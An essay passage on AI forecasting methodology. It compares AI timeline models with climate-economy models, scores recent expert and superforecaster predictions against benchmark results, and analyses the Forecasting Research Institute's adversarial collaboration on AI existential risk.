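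*Enough about AI timelines* argues that anyone whose plans change with every new forecast should look for a more robust plan. This is good advice for measures that help whenever AI arrives, but a ten-year programme to train safety researchers is of little use if AI arrives in three years. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' recommendations in policy exercises held in 2024 varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

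The contrast with DICE is only partial. The planner in GATE chooses how much to invest in AI, so the model yields a recommended level of investment, which depends on ρ and η, as in DICE.

### Forecasts that can be scored soon

With Stern's pure rate of time preference (ρ), more than half of the damage counted in PAGE, the climate-economy model he used, falls after 2200, so today's researchers won't live to check those estimates. AI forecasters, by contrast, sometimes learn within months whether they were right.

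The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts of scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leading systems had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

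The panel's next forecasts were tested even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

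The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from METR's May measurement, the horizon would reach eight hours before the end of 2026 if it doubled every four months, and by early 2027 if it doubled every seven months. Both groups must therefore have expected either a sharp slowdown or a lower starting point than METR's new figure.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd says his own forecasts were low partly because, in early 2025,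 he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Scores like these are a good test of growth rates but not of the bar. The same panel's median date for AGI is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Its record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much. The date also depends on the gap between scoring high on tests and doing every office job well, which no result so far measures.

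The score can also depend on the calculation method. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario placed the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 84%, in about July 2027. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

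Short-term accuracy has not yet shown which side is right about the long term. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risks, but the institute expects questions about 2030 to help answer this.

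Climate modellers can also check some of their work early. Dietz and colleagues tested the climate equations in DICE by comparing them with better physical models. The main difference is how soon the rest of the evidence arrives. Nobody can observe the damage at 5°C of warming for decades, but if Kokotajlo is right about when an automated coder will be built, forecasters will know by about 2028.

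### Data that limit the inputs

Nordhaus required ρ and η to reproduce the return on capital, which left him one free choice instead of two. Measured trends do something similar for AI inputs. If time horizons have doubled six times in the last 24 months, a modeller can't choose the doubling time and the speed-up per doubling independently. Two settings that both fit this invented record are:

| | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
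|---|---|---|
| Doublings in the past 24 months | 6 | 6 |
| Doublings in the first 12 of those months | 3 | 2.5 |
| Doublings in the next 12 months | 3 | 5.5 |
| Time needed for 10 more doublings | 40 months | 18 months |

The two settings differ by only half a doubling at the midpoint of the record, which would be hard to detect with a dozen AI systems, yet one puts the milestone more than twice as far away as the other. In DICE, matching the return on capital nearly determined the carbon price, but matching the past record constrains an AI date much less.

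A modeller in this position can report the date for each setting, or weight the settings and average. Averaging hides that the weights, which come from judgement, may determine the answer. More data would help quickly in this example, since the two predicted horizons differ almost sixfold after a year. But this requires tests that can measure such horizons, and METR's are already unreliable above 16 hours.

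Investors' behaviour might also constrain the timeline parameter. Sarma and colleagues regard capital spending on AI as informative because investors can lose money. But a company might spend the same amount to keep up with rivals or to sell useful products that fall far short of AGI.

Interest rates could offer a broader check through the Ramsey rule. With Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% and η of 2, people who expected consumption to grow by 10% a year would require a return of 21.5%. Much lower rates would suggest that few investors expect such growth soon. Market data are weaker evidence here than in the climate dispute, because Nordhaus used returns to learn what people prefer, and their behaviour is direct evidence of that. For AI, returns reveal only investors' beliefs about the future, which may be wrong.

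### Pauses and the fastest feasible date

In 2026, OpenAI and other developers paused some of their own training over safety concerns. The arrival date therefore depends partly on people's decisions. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts of the fastest feasible progress leave those decisions out.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the fastest feasible date is equally likely to fall at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, so the median is the start of 2029. One of them also sees a 50% chance that governments or companies will delay progress by three years, which moves the median for the actual date to mid-2030. If they publish these two medians without saying that only the second allows for delay, readers will see an 18-month disagreement, even though the forecasters agree about the technology.

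Climate modellers usually keep such questions apart by giving one result for current policies and another for the best policy. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasters to do the same, and to say how their forecast dates would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that an ordinary conditional forecast may not answer this causal question. Developers are more likely to pause once their systems have become dangerous, so a forecaster could expect AGI sooner in futures with a pause, even though pausing delays it.

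The case against giving pauses much weight is that a few weeks matter little when forecasts differ by years, and that one company's pause does little if its rivals continue. A long pause by all the leading developers would matter a great deal, and it would make the fastest-feasible forecast impossible to score, since nobody would know what the date would have been without the pause.

### Disagreement without a shared model

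The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for the source of a disagreement about AI without building a model. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It summarized the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

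In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the two groups worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Participants then made conditional forecasts, estimating how likely catastrophe would be if the answer to a question was yes and how likely if it was no.

An invented example shows how to use such answers to measure a question's value. The concerned side thinks a warning sign has a 40% chance of appearing by 2030, and would put the risk at 26% if it appears and 16% if it doesn't. The sceptics give the sign a 2% chance, and would put the risk at 2% if it appears and 0.06% if it doesn't. The two sides' risk estimates are now about 20 percentage points apart. That gap would grow to 24 points if the sign appeared and shrink to 16 if it didn't. Using the average of their two probabilities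 for the sign, 21%, the expected gap is 17.6 points, so answering the question should close about 11% of the current gap.

The researchers expected one of the best real questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, despite many hours of discussion. Unclear wording was also a problem. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell whether a question about AI's abilities required a system to break into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder than meeting the other criteria.

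The 5% is a crux measure, the share of a gap that evidence should close by a deadline, so it is not comparable with the share of today's gap that a substitution run explains. Two people might disagree entirely because of what they expect from systems far more capable than today's, and learn almost nothing about those systems by 2030.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that the groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century may therefore concern how soon powerful AI will arrive. But the thousand-year question also counted outcomes milder than extinction, such as very low well-being, so comparing the two sets of answers doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Asking both groups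 to estimate the risk by 2100 under the same assumed arrival date would have isolated it better.
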